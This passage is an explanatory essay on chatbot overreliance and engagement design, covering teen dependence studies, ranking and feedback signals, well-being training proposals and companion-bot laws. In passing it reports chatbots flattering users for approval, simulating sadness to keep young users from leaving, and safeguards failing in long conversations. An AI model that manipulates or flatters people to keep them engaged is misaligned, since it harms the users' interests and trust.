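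*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for support or creative play. They described losing sleep, falling behind at school, and quitting and then returning. Others said they had stopped after noticing the harm or becoming busier with friends.

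Both teams searched for words such as "addiction" or "addict", so the posts show what such cases are like but not how common they are. People also use "addicted" loosely, and a post rarely has enough detail to tell whether the writer has lost control or just feels guilty.

Other psychologists, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, warned in a 2025 critique that ordinary chatbot use risks being treated as a disorder. Suh and colleagues and Milton and colleagues both cite the critique, which calls for evidence of distress, harm and lost control before anyone describes intensive use as an addiction. Shen and colleagues reply that failing to recognise real problems also hurts people. These positions are compatible, since a teenager who keeps relapsing and failing at school would meet the critique's standard, while someone who only sends a lot of messages would not.

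### Relying on a tool

A person can need something without being addicted to it. Someone who can't read without glasses uses them all day and would be distressed to lose them, but she has no reason to cut down. Similarly, a translator might use an AI assistant 60 times a day, finish work early and forget about the assistant at weekends. She relies on it without being addicted, yet she would send more messages than most people who are struggling with their use.

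Whether a user can regulate her use is a better test of dependence than how much she uses the assistant. If Dana decides to stop after half an hour, fails night after night, and keeps losing sleep, that would be a sign of dependence even if she sent fewer messages than the translator. If she could easily stop but prefers to carry on, her wish to use the assistant less may be no more serious than a wish to read more poetry.

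The programmer whose skills are fading may have full control over when to use AI and still be worse off when it fails, or when an employer tests programmers without it. That is a reason to practise unaided, as pilots do. Treating the reliance as an addiction would suggest time limits, which would slow the programmer down without ensuring any practice.

Some people also rely on a chatbot because they have little else. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed had started with tasks such as emails or schoolwork and drifted into talking about their lives, often without noticing. One, who used a chatbot to talk through feelings, said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through", and others couldn't afford therapy. Any of them might look too dependent on AI on a questionnaire, but taking the chatbot away wouldn't give them a therapist or a friend. A study of whether it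 was harming them would therefore have to compare it with the support they could get without it.

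## Designing and regulating for considered preferences

A company can't tell from Dana's usage logs what she would choose on reflection, but it can look for better evidence than a message count or a thumbs-up. Platforms and researchers have tried surveys, patterns of return visits, delayed ratings, settings and reminders to take a break. Since 2025, lawmakers have also begun to restrict designs that keep people talking.

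### Surveys that feed a ranking model

A platform can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the predictions to its ranking scores. Suppose one post scores 0.6 for predicted engagement and 0.2 for predicted worth, and another scores 0.5 on both. The first post ranks higher on engagement alone. If the platform adds half of the worth score to the engagement score, the second post ranks higher, with 0.75 to the first post's 0.70.

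*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public documents and a one-day workshop with 18 people from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys asking users about individual items. One reported that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-run retention, but this was not true of every survey, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the link.

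The public evidence is better for quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer. Facebook switched off some of these scores, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and begun to grow. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and tests that short would probably have favoured the clickbait and tabloid videos.

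Engagement is still a useful signal. When some users were given a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But better retention doesn't mean that people's lives improve. Changes to ranking typically moved well-being and other broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower measures were easier to move. For example, hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

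Chat assistants can use a similar signal, the "love" reaction that some users leave on replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts these reactions. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions, which also correlated with long-term retention. But the signal mainly captures positive tone, so a company that relied on it alone could keep its users by flattering them.

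### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer what a session was worth from when the user comes back. They assume that impulsive appeal draws people back only briefly, while usefulness draws them back for longer. In their model,

visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is the user's background rate of visits, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each session. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits that a session's impulsive appeal and its usefulness directly trigger. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and β₁ is the larger.

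Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, with time in days. A session of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a useful session has the reverse. Right afterwards, the gossip raises the visit rate by 1.7 a day and the useful session raises it by 0.8. A day later, the increases are 0.07 and 0.15. Each session triggers half a visit in total, so the two can be distinguished by the timing of those visits but not by their number.

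The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, their method can separate the effects of usefulness and impulsive appeal given enough data. It can't do so if impulsive appeal lasts as long as usefulness. They tested the method only on data they generated from the same model. In those tests, recommending items by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible score, while recommending by engagement achieved about half that score when usefulness and impulsive appeal conflicted even slightly.

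Agarwal and colleagues also leave long-term addiction out of the model, which is a serious gap for AI companions. If Dana came back every night for a year out of habit, the method would probably count her visits as evidence that the companion was useful. But frequent returns can be a warning sign, as they were among young adults who felt dependent on chatbots. The proof also holds only if what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which wouldn't be true of an assistant that remembers past conversations.

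### Asking again later

A user can judge advice better after acting on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, and to rate it again when the extension detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel.

Over two weeks, eight people re-rated 71 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

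The sample is tiny, and most of the conversations were about homework. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five qualities, so the fall could be due to chance. Answering the same questions repeatedly made one participant more wary of the chatbot's praise, so the method may change the opinions it measures.

*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating the outcome. In its human study, people used a chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning about the outcome. Satisfaction fell sharply the second time with a model trained on immediate ratings, while a model trained on hindsight ratings scored higher. This is better evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the outcome of a purchase is much easier to simulate than how Dana and her sister will get on next year.

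### Settings and breaks

Settings for tone or length let people state a preference once, but few people change them. Most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' review said that a few percent of users, at most, used any control besides following accounts. Nearly everyone therefore gets the default. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when they had to opt out. Chatbots have an advantage here because users can state a preference in the conversation, such as "shorter, please", without opening a menu.

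OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for companies to do this. In its model, people's interest runs down with extended use, so a well-timed break can increase long-run engagement. A company following this model would suggest breaks at times chosen to bring people back, and these may not be the times when people would prefer to stop.

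Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders in a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from the time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, but most of those were harder to bypass than a reminder, which takes one tap to dismiss.

### One finished conversation, three objectives

Suppose Dana asks her assistant for help writing a message to her sister. After ten minutes she sends it and says thank you. The assistant can say goodnight or offer to talk about what to do if her sister doesn't reply. The table gives invented results for users in her position.

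| Objective | Measure | Say goodnight | Offer another topic | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Further messages per user that night | 0.2 | 2.4 | Offer |
| Momentary approval | Thumbs-ups per 100 users | 20 | 23 | Offer |
| Considered preference | Users per 100 who are glad the next evening that the conversation went as it did | 80 | 68 | Goodnight |

Of the 40 users who accept the offer, 20 are later glad, and of the 60 who decline, 48 are glad, which gives the total of 68. Those who decline are as satisfied as they would have been without the offer, so offering is better only if more than 80% of those who accept are glad they did.

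Some users might pass that test easily. If someone has said she is dreading her sister's reply, talking it through may be what she needs. So an assistant trained on the third objective wouldn't always end the conversation. It would have to learn when another topic is worth the user's time, which it can't learn from a count of messages.

### Training an assistant for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose in an August 2026 position paper that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

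The paper's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could score single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could follow up with users and favour whole conversations that led to less regret.

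For evaluation, the paper suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A large company could do this, since it would need about 6,300 users on each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. Training is harder, because one life-satisfaction score at the end of a month can't show which of the assistant's many replies mattered. Scoring single replies avoids this, but until someone shows that those scores predict later well-being, the model would just be trained on another substitute for it.

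The paper defines well-being broadly, as support for a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, without committing to one philosophical theory. But whoever picks a questionnaire to measure it has to decide what counts as well-being. A novelist who sees less of her friends while she finishes a book might score worse on relationships while living as she wants. Regret and progress towards the user's own goals are safer measures, because the user supplies the standard. The paper also proposes limits on harm to other people, which need a separate justification because a user may not regret the harm.

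The mode becomes paternalistic when the assistant acts against an informed user's wishes for her own good, for example by cutting Dana off because late-night chats are bad for the average user. Stopping after half an hour because she asked it to is not paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to the user's right to overrule the assistant, but a limit that Dana can cancel at midnight may not help her much. She could choose in advance to have any change to the limit take effect the next day, as the *Digital Addiction* experiment required.

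Making the mode optional also limits its reach. If people use it as rarely as they use the controls on social media, only a few percent would turn it on, and those who most enjoy flattery might be the least likely to. Making it the default would reach more people, including many who never wanted coaching.

### What companies say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold your attention", but it also tracks return visits and has set a target for daily users. These aims are compatible only if people come back because ChatGPT helped them.

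Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), quotes Anthropic's view that users shouldn't see their relationship with Claude "as more than it is". Neither statement comes with a measure of whether users are better off.

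Google's guidelines aim for the Gemini app to be "maximally helpful to users", while the figure Alphabet gives investors is the number of monthly users. Google's rules for under-18s are more specific. According to JCOTS, they bar the chatbot from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. Outsiders can more easily test whether Gemini follows these rules than whether it is helpful.

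In his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg says that Meta's AI will help people "be a better friend to those you care about". Meta's researchers judged its AI characters by breadth and depth figures, which don't measure whether anyone became a better friend. Meta has disclosed more about its metrics than the other three companies, which may use similar ones without publishing them.

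### Laws and inquiries

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the American state laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The table covers the rules most directly related to engagement.

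| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Most of the other state laws | Reasonable measures against manipulation and features that maximise engagement, such as points | The company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor |
| New York's S9051B | Limits on 12 categories of companion features, including simulated emotion and flattery | The user is under 18 |
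| EU AI Act | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | The service is an online platform that spreads users' content to the public |

New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the law can apply to general assistants, and every user gets the restricted version until the company establishes that they are an adult. The bill's sponsor had objected to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, usually doesn't cover private conversations with an assistant.

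Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had passed a bill that would require reminders for minors after three hours. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Such inquiries can reveal internal metrics but don't in themselves require a company to change its product.

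### Do the rules fit the evidence?

Dana would never see a three-hour reminder, and even Character.AI's active users averaged less than three hours a day in 2023. The reminder could still help in rare, severe cases, since JCOTS cites research linking very long conversations to delusions and to failures of chatbots' safeguards. But it wouldn't reach people who ask a chatbot about everything in short visits, or address the curiosity hooks that keep people for an extra minute or two.

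Rules against manipulative replies fit the evidence from the farewell experiment better. But that experiment tested adults, and most of these rules protect only minors. The EU's ban covers adults, but one extra minute is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if it happens every night.

Many laws also cover too few products. Most of the state laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship, though five use broader definitions. JCOTS cites a British survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

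JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate the design of all AI chatbots instead of their content. Its options include break reminders every two hours for all users, usage summaries, a ban on designs that make it hard to leave, and a default model with limited sycophancy. Follow-on questions would be off by default.

The rule on leaving has the most direct experimental support. Usage summaries have less support, but they could show someone how much time their short visits add up to in a week, which a reminder tied to one session can't. Turning off follow-on questions would remove teasers, but it could also remove useful questions, such as whether a headache came on suddenly, so the rule would need an exception for questions whose replies would change the answer. JCOTS suggests that Virginia could exempt chatbots that cut people off after three hours, but this might let an app keep someone talking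 for two and a half hours every night.

An earlier Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. Dependence is closer to the problem than session length is, but there is no agreed test for it. A company would also have to analyse people's most private conversations to look for it.

JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but it argues for acting anyway because some of the harms are severe. It proposes reviewing the results after a year. The review would be much more informative if companies first introduced reminders and summaries for a random half of users, then asked both halves a month later whether they were using the chatbot as much as they wanted to.
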